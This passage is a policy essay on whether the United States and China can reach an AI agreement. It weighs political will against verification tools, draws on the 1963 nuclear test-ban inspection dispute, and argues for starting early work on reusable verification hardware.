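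The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not describe how either side could check that the other complied.

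*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. It describes the plan as technically sufficient but acknowledges that the political conditions for it do not yet exist. Lewis, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, goes further and calls demands for an international agreement premature. He argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting limits, and that the world may never need a separate agreement on it.

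Political will depends partly on the tools, though. Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. Leaders may refuse a deal in 2027 that they would have signed if a trusted meter had existed.

Better tools don't guarantee agreement either. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides failed to agree and signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

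He expects a similar cycle with AI. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. Opponents of the agreement then use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. A long approval process would give those opponents more chances to make such demands, because any reviewer's objection could become one.

Daley also concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If one country believes that a lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let a rival monitor its progress, however good the equipment.

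Political will is probably the bigger constraint today, but it can change much faster than agencies can approve a tool. Chatham House suggests that lasting rules for AI may emerge only in response to a crisis. Suppose a crisis leads both governments to sign an agreement 36 months from now, and that designing and approving the tool takes 42 months. If that work starts today, the tool is ready six months after the signing. If it starts only at the signing, the tool is ready 78 months from now, and the agreement has to rely on other kinds of evidence for its first 42 months.

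If the two countries never reach an agreement, most of that early work is wasted. The money lost would be small compared with what either country spends on AI. Losing the experts' time would be more serious, because few people work on verification. If Lewis is right that nobody can yet say what a treaty should limit, the experts would do better to start with parts that many different agreements could use, such as power meters and secure computers, than with a mediator designed for one deal.
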